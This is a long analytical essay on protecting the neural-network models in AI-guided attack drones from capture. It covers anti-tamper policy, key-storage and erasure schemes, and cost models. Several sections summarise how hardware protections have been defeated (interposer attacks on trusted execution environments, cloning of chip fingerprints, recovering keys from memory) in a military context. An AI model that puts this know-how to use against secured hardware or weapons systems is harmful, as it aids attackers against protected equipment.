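No public case appears to show an army using a recovered model to defeat the drones it came from. The closest is a Russian claim of 6 December 2026. Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026) ("Russian engineers hacked the brain of the Ukrainian Hornet drone") reports Kuzyakin's statement to the news agency TASS that his team had opened the Hornet's "brains" with neural-network hacking algorithms and flight simulation. He said they put the computer into a "cybernetic sleep", in which it flew missions and found and destroyed targets, until the engineers fully understood how it worked. He also said they had gained access to protocols and data libraries.

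What he describes resembles a standard engineering test, in which a computer on a bench receives artificial sensor data and behaves as if it were flying. The test works without reading the model's weights, provided the computer starts. If the claim is true, Russia can run tests on the model in private, which is what makes a recovered model valuable. But the published accounts include no files, recordings or test results, and they don't mention any countermeasure that came out of the work.

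Russia's known defences against the Hornet are older and simpler. In June, an artillery commander quoted by the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta credited radar and jamming, and in October Sputnik Brasil added small arms. The striped trucks also appeared six months before Kuzyakin's announcement. Unfamiliar paint is such an obvious idea that Russia could have thought of it without examining a wreck, though it could also have learned something from an early one.

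The lack of a public case of an army exploiting a recovered model is only weak evidence that such models are useless. Drones that choose or track targets with a neural network have been common for only a short time, so armies have had few chances to exploit one. An army that succeeded would keep quiet. Outsiders would also struggle to notice the effect, since a truck that a drone overlooked looks like any other truck that arrived safely.

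Paint, however, is harder to keep secret than a decoded file. An army that had found a pattern to defeat a whole fleet would want it on thousands of vehicles, and soldiers and civilians would photograph them within days, as they did the zebra trucks. So far, the patterns in such photographs look improvised, which is weak evidence that neither side has yet used recovered weights to design camouflage on a large scale. But a calculated pattern need not look strange. The study of Voronoi camouflage describes earlier designs that took their main colours from the surroundings to deceive people as well as detectors.

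## Anti-tamper measures and how they fail

To copy a captured drone's model or test camouflage against it, an enemy must first read the data on the drone's computer or at least get the computer to run. Owners use anti-tamper measures to prevent or delay this. Several of these measures work well on a burnt wreck found days later but badly on a drone that lands softly with its battery connected.

### What American policy protects

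The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), better known as Directive 5200.47E, defines anti-tamper as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information. This is meant to hinder others from developing countermeasures, acquiring the technology or altering the system. By including "or delay", the department acknowledges that a captured weapon may eventually be exploited. It last changed the directive in December 2020, mainly to move responsibility to another office. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2020), lists that version as current.

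A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines critical program information as the parts of a capability that give American forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. Its examples are software algorithms and specific hardware. How much protection a program needs depends on its exposure (how likely an adversary is to obtain the weapon) and the consequence of compromise (the advantage lost and the time and money needed to regain it). Exposure is near its highest for a drone that flies one way into enemy territory.

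A trained network could well count as a software algorithm, but much of what surrounds it does not qualify for anti-tamper protection. Woods (2023), the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper at the time, listed the exclusions in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*. They include unmodified commercial products, waypoints and target locations, as well as data from users and sensors, though such data may be classified. Under these rules, a Jetson module and the mission data for one flight would get no anti-tamper protection, while a network that the developers had trained themselves might. The rules are less clear about a public network that the developers retrained only slightly.

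The directive also covers exports, including government sales, direct sales by manufacturers and transfers of surplus equipment. A foreign buyer can study a working weapon for years, usually with manuals and spare parts, without waiting for one to crash. The Secretary of the Air Force, who manages anti-tamper for the whole department, must therefore confirm that a system with critical program information meets its anti-tamper requirements before it leaves the country. The department says this makes sales possible, because it can sell a protected weapon to a country it would not trust with an unprotected one.

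The US Department of Defense has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999 and has struggled to apply it. In March 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that deciding which technologies were critical was subjective, so people could disagree about the same one. It also found that no organisation could see all the programs, and that managers treated anti-tamper as an extra requirement that threatened their budgets and schedules, especially when it came late in development. GAO recommended that the department work out whether it had the staff and resources for the job, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

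GAO's 2008 follow-up, *Defense Acquisitions*, still called for department-wide direction. In 2023, nineteen years after GAO's first report, Woods counted more than 100 official documents that use the term "critical program information". Some follow the 2008 definition, some the 2015 one, and some neither.

### The key travels with the weapon

Encryption at rest protects a stolen laptop because its owner carries the password. A weapon that has to start and fight without contact must unlock its own model. The key $K$ is therefore on board, or the weapon can calculate it:

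$$K = f(s, c)$$

Here $s$ is the data stored on the drive, $c$ is a secret inside the chip, and $f$ is the calculation that the start-up software performs. The finder can get around the cipher by reading $c$, or by making the chip calculate $f$ and capturing the result. Secure boot blocks the second route only until somebody finds a way past it, as the Berlin students did with Tesla's computer.

Engineers can get around this by keeping part of the key outside the weapon:

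$$K = K_{\text{chip}} \oplus K_{\text{out}}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. If $K_{\text{out}}$ is random, reading $K_{\text{chip}}$ reveals nothing about $K$, because every possible key is still equally likely. But the weapon needs both parts to decrypt the model, so $K_{\text{out}}$ must be gone before the finder arrives.

The launch crew can load $K_{\text{out}}$ into memory that keeps its contents only while it has power. If the crash tears off the battery, the key is lost without a sensor having to trigger its erasure. But if a drone comes down gently with 60 watt-hours left and its computer draws 10 watts, the key survives for six hours, and a team that arrives in time can connect its own battery. Ordinary working memory also takes seconds to fade after the power fails, or minutes if it is cold, and researchers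 have used this to recover disk-encryption keys from PCs.

A one-way drone can do better, because it needs the key only once. It can decrypt the model into working memory and erase $K_{\text{out}}$ while still on the launcher. Erasing the key at launch is more reliable than erasing it on capture, because the crew is there to check that the erasure worked. The weights are still in working memory, so a drone recovered with its computer running remains a risk, but someone who finds it a day later should get only encrypted files. However, the drone can't recover from a restart in flight, so even a brief power interruption would leave it without its model.

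That option is much less attractive for a weapon that has to restart alone. An uncrewed submarine such as the Dive-LD may have to reboot after a fault on the sixth day of a ten-day mission, and a drone may wait in a box for weeks before it launches itself. Their developers need a key that stays in the weapon when the power is lost, which means it will still be there after capture.

Loading keys also creates work and risk at the front. Every crew needs a loading device, which the enemy may capture, and a tired crew may load the wrong key. If the whole fleet uses the same $K_{\text{out}}$, one leak removes the protection from all of it.

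### A key made from a chip's imperfections

Another approach derives the chip's secret from tiny differences between its transistors instead of storing it. When certain memory cells receive power, these differences push each cell towards 0 or 1, in a pattern that is nearly the same at every start but differs from chip to chip. Engineers call a circuit that uses such a pattern a physical unclonable function.

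"Nearly the same" is not good enough for a key, since one wrong bit makes it useless. The manufacturer therefore records the pattern $R$ once, turns the key into a longer number $C$ by repeating each bit, say 15 times, and stores $h = R \oplus C$ on the chip. At a later start the chip reads a slightly different pattern $R'$ and calculates

$$h \oplus R' = C \oplus (R \oplus R')$$

The result is $C$ with an error wherever the pattern has changed. The chip recovers each key bit by taking the majority in its group of 15. If each cell has a 10% chance of changing, the majority is wrong for about one key bit in 30,000, and a 128-bit key comes out right 99.6% of the time. Real designs use more efficient codes.

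A dead chip of this kind contains no key that an enemy could find with a microscope, which helps because most wrecks are badly damaged. But an intact chip rebuilds its key in the enemy's laboratory just as it did on the launcher. The name "unclonable" is also too strong. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues in Berlin read the pattern of one chip's memory from the faint infrared light its cells emitted, then altered a second chip to produce the same pattern.

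### Sending the key in flight

The owner can also send $K_{\text{out}}$ by radio after launch. This protects drones that fail on the launcher or crash before the key arrives, but after that a drone is no better protected than one whose crew loaded the key beforehand. If the owner waits until the drone is near its target, the enemy can jam the signal and the drone never gets its model. Developers often put a model on board so that the weapon can work without a radio link, and the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia transmitted no signals.

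A developer could instead derive $K_{\text{out}}$ from the drone's surroundings, such as its position in the target area, but there are too few possible positions for this to work well. An area of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres contains $10^8$ 100-metre squares, and a computer that tests a million a second would try them all in 100 seconds. The developer can make each test slower, but a finder who knows roughly where the drone was going needs far fewer tests.

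### Detecting capture and erasing the key

The table compares these ways of hiding the key with measures that react to capture or restrict what the computer can do.

| Measure | Trigger | What it protects | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in memory that needs power | Power loss | Encrypted files | A battery that survives, or a fast recovery team |
| Key from the chip's imperfections | None; the key is absent whenever the chip is off | Encrypted files on a dead computer | An intact chip that the finder can run or probe |
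| Key sent in flight | A message from the owner | Drones lost before it arrives | Jamming |
| Tamper-detecting enclosure | A broken wire, light, or a change in pressure or temperature | Keys inside the enclosure | A dead sensor battery, or a laboratory that gets round the sensors |
| Zeroization | Impact, tampering, a timer or the end of the mission | Keys and the files they lock | A trigger that never comes, or power loss beforehand |
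| Remote erasure | An operator's command | Whatever the command deletes | A lost link, or copies left in flash memory |
| Explosive self-destruction | A fuze, timer or command | Everything close to the charge | A dud |
| Trusted execution environment | None; always active | Data in use, against other software | Physical access, or a design flaw |
| Model locked to one chip | None; always active | The model, against use on other hardware | The original chip, if it still runs |

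A tamper-detecting enclosure typically surrounds the circuit with a mesh of fine wires. If someone drills or cuts through the mesh, a wire breaks and a controller erases the keys. Payment terminals use the same idea, and researchers have repeatedly got round it. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge tapped the card data in two certified terminals without setting off the sensors, using only a bent paper clip for one of them. A military enclosure should be better than those of cheap, mass-produced terminals, but the Cambridge team had to find only one gap.

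The sensors also work only while they have power. If the key is stored in memory that runs on the same battery, it is erased when the battery dies, so the loss of power doesn't expose it. But a key in permanent memory remains, and the laboratory can simply wait for the battery to run down before opening the enclosure.

Sensitive tamper sensors are hard to use in a weapon because launch shock, vibration, frost and rain can all look like tampering. If each of five sensors gives a false alarm once in 1,000 flights, about 0.5% of drones would erase their own keys, or 50 in a fleet of 10,000. An army may accept that loss, but its engineers will be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, which also helps the examiner.

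Zeroization works best on keys because they are small. A 32-byte key can be overwritten in a fraction of a millisecond, which makes the whole encrypted drive unreadable. Overwriting a 64-gigabyte drive itself at 500 megabytes a second takes a little over two minutes, and a falling drone may not have that long. Erasing the key also avoids the problem of old copies left behind in flash memory, provided the key was never stored in flash. NVIDIA's disk-encryption scheme lets a Jetson recompute its passphrase at every start, so a developer who wants fast erasure would probably have to add a separate memory to hold part of the key.

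Deciding when the drone should erase the key is harder. An impact sensor won't react to a soft landing. Erasing the key when the radio link fails would disable the drone whenever the enemy jams it. A rule based on position depends on accurate navigation. If Iran spoofed the RQ-170's navigation, as the Iranian engineer said, a rule to erase everything outside friendly territory would not have helped.

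### The MQ-9 over the Black Sea

A human operator can sometimes tell that an aircraft is lost when its onboard systems can't detect this. On 14 March 2023 a Russian Su-27 fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, and the crew had to bring the drone down in the water. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023) relays a report that the operators took steps to erase the drone's sensitive software before it came down. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, spoke of "mitigating measures" and said that "whatever was of value is no longer of value". Scientific American's *What High-Tech Prizes Does the Downed U.S. Drone Hold?* says this may mean the US can disable or destroy some of the drone's technology remotely.

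Conditions for remote erasure were good because the MQ-9 had a working link and a crew who knew it was going down. A drone flying alone under jamming has none of these advantages. Because people fly the MQ-9 remotely, it also has less need for an onboard model like the one the Molniya uses to choose a target.

American officials have not publicly explained what the operators erased, or how they knew that the command had worked. If they erased encryption keys, the rest of the storage probably became useless at once. If they deleted files, some copies may have survived in flash memory. The video of the collision that the US released shows nothing about the erasure.

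What Russia recovered is also uncertain. Milley said the drone had probably broken up and lay under 4,000 to 5,000 feet (about 1,200 to 1,500 metres) of water, according to CBS News. A Crimean news outlet, citing a source close to Russia's defence ministry, reported that Russia had retrieved debris from a depth of 900 metres near Sevastopol. A week after the crash, the US was not trying to recover the drone, according to the Washington Examiner's *US drone hit by Russian pilot ‘sank to an unrecoverable depth’* (2023). Russia does not appear to have published any data from the drone, which could mean that the data was erased, that the recovery failed or that Russia kept what it found secret.

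David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Scientific American that the loss of a standard MQ-9 would not be significant. The US had lost MQ-9s over Yemen, Libya and Syria between 2017 and 2020, and others had already exploited and shared parts of the aircraft. Erasing software does not protect sensors and airframes, but those of the standard MQ-9 were no longer much of a secret by 2023.

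### Explosives and vanishing chips

When an attack drone's warhead detonates, it usually destroys the onboard computer. If the warhead fails, a separate charge beside the processor can sometimes destroy the computer, but not if the same fault disables both.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drones fail to explode and that their self-destruct charges fail one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, about five drones survive for the enemy to recover. But if half of the 50 failed because of a dead battery that also powers the charge, all 25 of those survive, plus two or three of the others, or about 28 in all. A separate battery for the charge would help, but it adds weight, and an extra explosive with its own power supply makes the drone more dangerous for the crew that carries and launches it. A charge that only breaks the circuit board may also leave a readable memory chip, as the examination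 of the burnt-out airbag unit showed.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, looked for a less crude method. Its *Vanishing Programmable Resources* argued that armies can't track and recover all the electronics they scatter over a battlefield, and asked for devices that could disappear "in a controlled, triggerable manner" but perform about as well as commercial parts. The agency awarded Honeywell $2.5 million in December 2013 and IBM $3.4 million in February 2014, according to the Lyncean Group. IBM planned to attach chips to strained glass. A radio signal would shatter the glass and destroy the chip. FedScoop's *DARPA's VAPR program* describes the same idea with a modified form of Gorilla Glass, the material that covers many phones.

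The program, known as VAPR, produced working demonstrations. In 2015 PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, showed a chip on stressed glass that broke into tiny pieces when a small heater warmed one spot. Other teams made polymer panels that turned directly from solid to gas. The program's manager, Troy Olsson, said such materials had exceeded expectations, and DARPA started a follow-on called ICARUS for air vehicles that would deliver supplies and then vanish, according to I-Connect007.

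DARPA does not appear to have published a closing report on VAPR or announced a weapon that uses it. The demonstrations involved much simpler objects than a Jetson module, which has a processor, several memory chips and a heat sink, and connects to a separate drive. All the memory chips would have to break. Shattering glass avoids the danger a second explosive would pose to the crew, but the radio trigger needs a signal and the heater needs power, so the glass chips in a drone with a dead battery would probably stay intact.

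### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from all other software, including the operating system. Cloud companies use it so that customers don't have to trust the company's administrators. In a drone, it could keep the keys, or even the model, from an examiner who had logged in.

Confidential computing was not designed to withstand physical attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the version that the chip maker AMD builds into its server processors, explains that the design trusts whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. That assumption fails after a capture, because the enemy then has the machine.

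Memory and speed are further problems. Neural networks normally run on a graphics processor or a special accelerator, outside the protected part of the main processor. *MirageNet* (2026) therefore keeps only the decryption keys and a minimum of data and calculation inside the protected part, and leaves most of the model encrypted outside it. In *Tessera*'s example, a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory reserves 2 for a protected area, leaving 6 for everything else even when the area is idle. A network of a few megabytes would need far less, but moving its data in and out for every frame would still take time.

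In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks that showed how cheaply someone with physical access can break these environments.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Limited access to the motherboard | Protected data |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | A key that vouches for the machine |
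| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Control of the operating system's core | Keys that vouch for the machine, and other signing keys |

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all place a small circuit board, an interposer, between the memory and the processor. The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university where part of its team works, and the figures for WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Keysight (2025) emphasises that Battering RAM and WireTap need neither a software bug nor an exotic laboratory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) cites a figure of three minutes for TEE.fail, which presumably leaves out the time needed to build the equipment and take over the operating system.

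The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but it always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way:

$$Y = E_K(a, X)$$

Here $X$ is the data, $a$ the address and $Y$ the encrypted result. Someone who watches the connection can't decrypt $Y$, but can tell when the same $X$ appears at the same address again. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this in *TEE.fail* against a program that creates digital signatures. Such a program prepares a table of intermediate results, then chooses entries using a few bits of a secret number at a time. With four bits, the table has 16 entries. The attackers record the encrypted form of each entry as the program writes it, then see which one it reads back. Each match reveals four bits, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number.

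Battering RAM also exploits this repetition, but its interposer actively redirects addresses so that two of them lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as harmless.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix this in existing chips. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks, and the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software update can remove the flaw, according to SecurityWeek. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a fix would require a new encryption circuit in the processor. An older Intel design for PCs changed the encryption at every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai therefore proposes certificates that prove which organisation manages a machine, so that customers can choose one in a guarded building. These certificates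 can't protect a captured weapon, because the enemy already has physical control of it.

These results don't transfer directly to drones. The targets were servers with removable memory cards, so an interposer could fit into the slot. A Jetson's memory chips are soldered to the module, which makes the work slower and riskier. Chuang and colleagues also had to modify the operating system to route the data they wanted to the one memory channel they could observe, and secure boot would block that on a well-configured drone. But the vendors' assumption about physical access is wrong for any captured weapon.

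The stolen keys could also matter for weapons that receive secrets by radio. Before the owner sends a drone a new key, the drone should prove that it is genuine and still runs the original software. WireTap defeated a similar check by using a forged proof to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and receive a secret seed from it. An enemy who extracted the equivalent key from one drone might be able to impersonate it and ask for the keys to the next version of the model.

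### Models that run on only one chip

Tessera proposes a way to tie a model to a single device. The developer encrypts the weights with a key $k$ and then locks that key with the chip's public key $p$:

$$B = \mathrm{Enc}_p(k,\ h)$$

Only the private key inside the chip can open $B$. $h$ is a fingerprint of the certificate that signs the approved program, and the chip releases $k$ only to a program whose certificate matches $h$. A circuit between the memory and the neural accelerator then decrypts the weights in 64-byte pieces just before the accelerator uses them, so readable weights never reach the main memory. This would have stopped the copying of weights that Tessera demonstrated on a Jetson AGX Xavier. The projected loss of memory speed is only 1.6%, but nobody has built the chip.

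The design assumes that nobody opens the chip, disturbs it with voltage faults or measures its emissions, but a military laboratory would try these methods on a captured device. Software attacks are also a risk. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD server processor derives its identity keys.

An enemy who recovers a model locked to its original module has to break the lock before running it on other modules. But the recovered module, if it still works, may be enough for testing camouflage even with the lock intact.

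*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also describes a more radical option, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. There would be no model file to copy, but the owner couldn't update the network. A drone maker that modifies its product every two or three months would have to order new chips each time.

### Traps for the examiner

Some measures target the person who opens the drone. Russian sources report finding explosives and, more recently, malware in captured Ukrainian drones. A Telegram message from a project that trains Russian drone operators, relayed by Матюшенко, says that the Ukrainians had previously added chemicals and surveillance devices as well as explosives, and that operators had now found "several worm-infected birds".

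A video that circulated on social media described several versions. Euromaidan Press, *Forbes* and iHLS repeat its claim that one version burns out the USB port when someone connects the drone to a computer. Others reportedly prevent reprogramming, let the Ukrainians take over a reused drone, or reveal its new operator's location.

Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* notes that the video appears to come from Russian sources. The accounts include no sample of the code, so outsiders can't tell how common the malware is or whether every version works. Burning out a port would normally take a special circuit, not just software. The idea is still plausible, because Russian units had been short of small drones and were reusing Ukrainian ones that had come down, so some would have triggered a trap.

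The examiner triggers the malware by doing something such as connecting a cable or opening the case, so it needs neither a link nor a crash sensor. It can stop work at a front-line workshop that plugs a captured drone into its only laptop. A careful laboratory will X-ray the drone first, use a computer with no network connection, and copy the memory chips without starting the drone's software, so the malware never runs. The main effect on such a laboratory is that it has to treat every drone as dangerous, including those with no trap.

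### What the tests measure

The published research mostly measures the equipment cost and time an attack requires, and both can fall quickly. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of watching a server's memory traffic at about $170,000. They did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. In the attack on Tesla's computer, nearly all the time went into preparation. An estimate of how long a measure delays attackers may therefore hold only for the first laboratory that tries, and only until someone publishes the method.

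The Pentagon has better information about its own weapons. The directive requires evaluations by people outside the program, and Woods describes a final review in which experts examine the finished design and report on the remaining risk. Almost none of this information is public. Information about vulnerabilities is commonly classified as secret or higher, according to the Department of Defense's *PPP Outline and Guidance* (2011). Programs must request even the format of an anti-tamper plan through a site that requires a government access card, according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's training university.

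The secrecy has a good reason, since an enemy who reads that an enclosure resists for three months learns that three months are enough. But it leaves outsiders, including smaller drone makers and allied armies, with little basis for choosing between measures. Actual captures, including those of the RQ-170 and the Dive-LD, haven't supplied the missing evidence. For AI-guided weapons, no public figure shows how many weeks any of these measures has delayed an enemy.

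## When a cheap drone's model is worth protecting

There are no public figures on how long protection lasts, so the owner of a fleet of cheap drones has to plan with assumptions. The most important is how many drones the enemy will recover, because every drone normally carries the same weights and the enemy needs only one readable computer to get them.

### The chance of losing one readable unit

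If each lost drone independently has probability $p$ of leaving the enemy a readable computer, the chance of at least one from $N$ losses is $1 - (1-p)^N$. The same formula applies to repeated fault attacks on a chip. With an assumed $p$ of 2%, the chance passes 50% at the 35th loss and reaches about 98% after 200 losses.

Making readable wrecks rarer helps little unless they become extremely rare. If the owner halves $p$ to 1%, the chance of at least one readable wreck in 200 losses is still 87%. To keep that chance at 10%, the owner would have to reduce $p$ to about one in 1,900 for 200 losses, or one in 95,000 for 10,000 losses. A self-destruct charge or an impact sensor is unlikely to be that reliable.

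Encryption works differently, because an enemy who can break it on one intact computer can usually break it on the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the enemy has a method that makes 4% of wrecks readable, and otherwise has none. The average $p$ is still 2%, but the chance of at least one readable wreck in 200 losses is only 50%, and further losses hardly change it. A larger fleet therefore weakens the protection from charges and sensors, but not from sound encryption.

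The US has already lost cheap strike drones in places where others could pick them up. LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, costs $10,000 to $55,000, according to Sandboxx. On 2 March 2026 a social media account reported that locals in Iraq appeared to have recovered one almost entirely intact. *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reported that in September a fisherman hauled in a drone, apparently from the same family, off Florida, and that Eglin Air Force Base admitted it had lost one.

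Photographs alone can reveal some of a drone's hardware. OSMP, an online catalogue of munition images, has a photograph of a LUCAS drone with a white square that appears to be a Starlink antenna. Similar pictures started a discussion among Russian commentators, and Elon Musk replied that the drone uses Starshield, a separate government network. Public accounts don't establish whether LUCAS carries a model that recognises targets, or whether anyone has read the data on its computer.

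### What a delay is worth

Since a large fleet will probably give up a readable unit sooner or later, the owner can treat protection as a way to gain time. Let $T$ be the number of days a model stays in service, $t$ the day on which the enemy takes the first readable unit, and $d$ the days needed to extract the model. The enemy then has the model for this share of its service life:

$$E = \frac{T - t - d}{T}$$

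If the owner replaces the model every 60 days, the enemy captures the first readable unit on day 10, and extraction takes 5 days, then the enemy has the model for 45 of the 60 days, or 75%. (Day 10 is the average if the army loses five drones a day and $p$ is 2%, since the first readable one then comes after 50 losses on average.) Protection that adds 30 days to the extraction cuts the share to 25%. The owner could also cut it to 25% without extra protection by replacing the model every 20 days.

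All these figures are assumptions, and the 30 days may apply only to the first model. Once engineers have found a fault attack that works, they can read the next version within days. A delay holds up better across versions when it comes from work the enemy has to repeat for each one, such as measuring emissions.

The calculation also treats each new model as a complete surprise. In practice, a pattern made from one version will probably still work to some extent after an ordinary update. Let $s$ be the share of the old model's usefulness that carries over to its successor. The enemy has this much even before reading the new version, so the average over the service life is

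$$V = E + (1 - E)\,s$$

If the models are unrelated, $s$ is 0 and the result doesn't change. If $s$ is 0.8, the enemy has 95% of the possible benefit without the extra 30-day delay and 85% with it, so the delay reduces the exposure by 10 percentage points instead of 50.

On the other hand, an enemy who has the weights still has to turn them into a countermeasure. If that takes another 30 days, the enemy benefits for only 15 of the model's 60 days in use, or not at all if protection has delayed the enemy by 30 days. The Ukrainian researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months, in which case the owner would have withdrawn a 60-day model before the enemy could respond to it. Most of the danger would then come from what its successors share with it.

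### What protection may cost per drone

Ukrainian attack drones can cost as little as $300, compared with well over $100,000 for the American Switchblade 600, according to Responsible Statecraft. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes Drone Dominance, a Pentagon program to buy small one-way attack drones in four phases, with the price expected to fall from $5,000 per drone in the first phase to $2,300 in the last. Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026) uses a figure of $35,000 for LUCAS.

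The AI hardware can be cheap too. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for around $50 to $100, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study by Bondar for the American think tank CSIS. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as the cheapest complete drone.

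An army with a fixed budget can protect its drones or buy more of them. Let $C$ be the price of a drone, $c$ the extra cost of protecting it, and $x$ the share of hits that the enemy prevents while it has the full benefit of the model. Protection gives more hits for the same money if

$$\frac{c}{C} < \frac{1 - xV_1}{1 - xV_0} - 1$$

where $V_0$ is the exposure without the extra delay and $V_1$ the exposure with it. If $x$ is 20%, the limit is about 12% of the drone's price when successive models are unrelated, and about 2.5% when $s$ is 0.8. The table applies these assumptions to the published prices.

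| Drone | Price | Limit if successors are unrelated | Limit if successors are similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest Ukrainian attack drones | $300 | $35 | $7 |
| Drone Dominance, last phase | $2,300 | $270 | $57 |
| Drone Dominance, first phase | $5,000 | $590 | $120 |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | $4,100 | $860 |
| Switchblade 600 | $100,000 or more | $11,800 | $2,500 |

If the enemy could prevent 40% of hits, the limits would be more than twice as high. Even the lower limits would pay for basic protection. A Jetson Orin already supports encryption at rest and secure boot, so the main cost is the engineers' time. Commercial security chips that store a key cost about a dollar each in bulk, but the makers of military secure processors don't seem to publish prices.

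The best public indication of design costs dates from 2016, when the US Air Force planned to spend $49 million over five years on anti-tamper research, in contracts of $500,000 to $2 million each, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air Force Unveils Weapon Systems Anti-Tamper Program*. If each Drone Dominance manufacturer paid for one project of that size, it would add $200 to $800 per drone in the first phase, which divides 30,000 drones among 12 manufacturers, or 2,500 each on average. It would add $17 to $67 per drone in the last phase, when five manufacturers share an order for 150,000, or 30,000 each on average. A design that is too expensive for a small batch can therefore be affordable in a large one, even though the drones in the large batch are cheaper.

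The main drawback of certification is delay. Validating an encryption module under FIPS 140, the US government's standard, has often taken more than a year, many times the life of a 60-day model. Developers can usually change the weights afterwards without revalidating the module, so the delay mainly affects the first version.

Handling keys takes up crews' time for as long as a drone is in service. Small Wars Journal puts Ukraine's use of small drones at more than 10,000 a month. If loading a key takes two minutes, crews would spend about 333 hours a month loading keys onto 10,000 drones, much of it close to the front. Having the pilot type in a code is quicker. According to CSIS, the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, requires a PIN before each mission so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use the targeting function. But unless the PIN also unlocks encrypted storage,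 an examiner may be able to read the model without it.

### How often developers replace their models

CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers retrain their recognition models frequently because Russia keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. CSIS does not give an interval in days. The engineers favour small models trained on small datasets, which take less time to retrain and can run on cheap chips. According to Bondar, Russian companies that sell to both civilian and military customers retrain their models continuously.

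The clearest figure for how quickly a model can be updated comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely. A new drone model might be ready as quickly, but the drones that need it may be in storage. If a depot holds three months' supply, crews will still be launching drones with the old model long after the new one is ready, unless someone unpacks and updates them.

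Retraining the same network on a few thousand more pictures also does little to reduce $s$. Making $s$ small would require starting from another network or changing the data substantially, then testing again whether the result is good enough. According to CSIS, Ukraine's Defence Ministry has a separate set of pictures for such tests, including some of tanks hidden in bushes or under anti-drone nets. Developers don't use any of these pictures in training.

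### Other ways to limit the loss

The owner could give different drones different models. With ten variants in equal numbers, 200 losses would include 20 of each. At a $p$ of 2%, the chance that the enemy reads a particular variant is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, so on average the enemy would have about three of the ten. The developers would have to train and test all ten, and some drones would carry a model that performs worse than the best one. The variants would also have to differ enough that a countermeasure to one doesn't work on the rest.

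Buying from several manufacturers creates less variety if they share a software supplier, and dozens of drone makers use The Fourth Law's module. The plan for Drone Dominance is also to cut the number of manufacturers from 12 to five. If each manufacturer uses its own model and they share the orders equally, a captured drone whose model can be read would expose the model used by 8% of the fleet at the start and 20% at the end.

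Another option is to keep the most sensitive functions off the drone. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* predicts that the most capable models will need to run on computers outside the drone, connected by links that an enemy can jam. Jamming rules out this option in many of the places where armies most want AI. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance.

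A human operator can still do part of the flying. CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flew parts of its route autonomously, while an operator mostly controlled the final approach. An enemy who recovers such a drone may learn how it navigates but will not find a model that chooses its target.

Developers can also use models that are already public. Ukraine has retrained publicly available models on its own combat footage, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The company ZIR System trained its recognition software on open-source data, CSIS reports. An enemy gains little by copying a captured model of this kind.

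A drone that runs a public model can still be fooled, because the enemy can download the same network and use it as a surrogate. Retraining on combat footage makes the fielded model less predictable, but the retrained model is then worth protecting. The footage is safer than the model because it doesn't have to be on the drone. Ukraine's Defence Ministry lets approved companies train on selected parts of its dataset inside a protected system.

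### What American programs ask for

The Congressional Research Service's (2026) description of "attritable" covers the loss of the drone but not how much the enemy may learn from it. According to Small Wars Journal, no law, regulation or formal policy defines the term, although Congress has repeatedly asked for a definition.

The Pentagon's orders of July 2025 concentrate on speed. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth, blames red tape for leaving American units without the small drones they need. Under one of the accompanying instructions, quoted by Fox News, small drones should be "cheap, rapidly replaceable, and categorized as consumable". The orders also remove the two smallest size groups from older tracking systems. That saves paperwork, but an army that doesn't track individual drones may not know which keys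 or model version it has lost.

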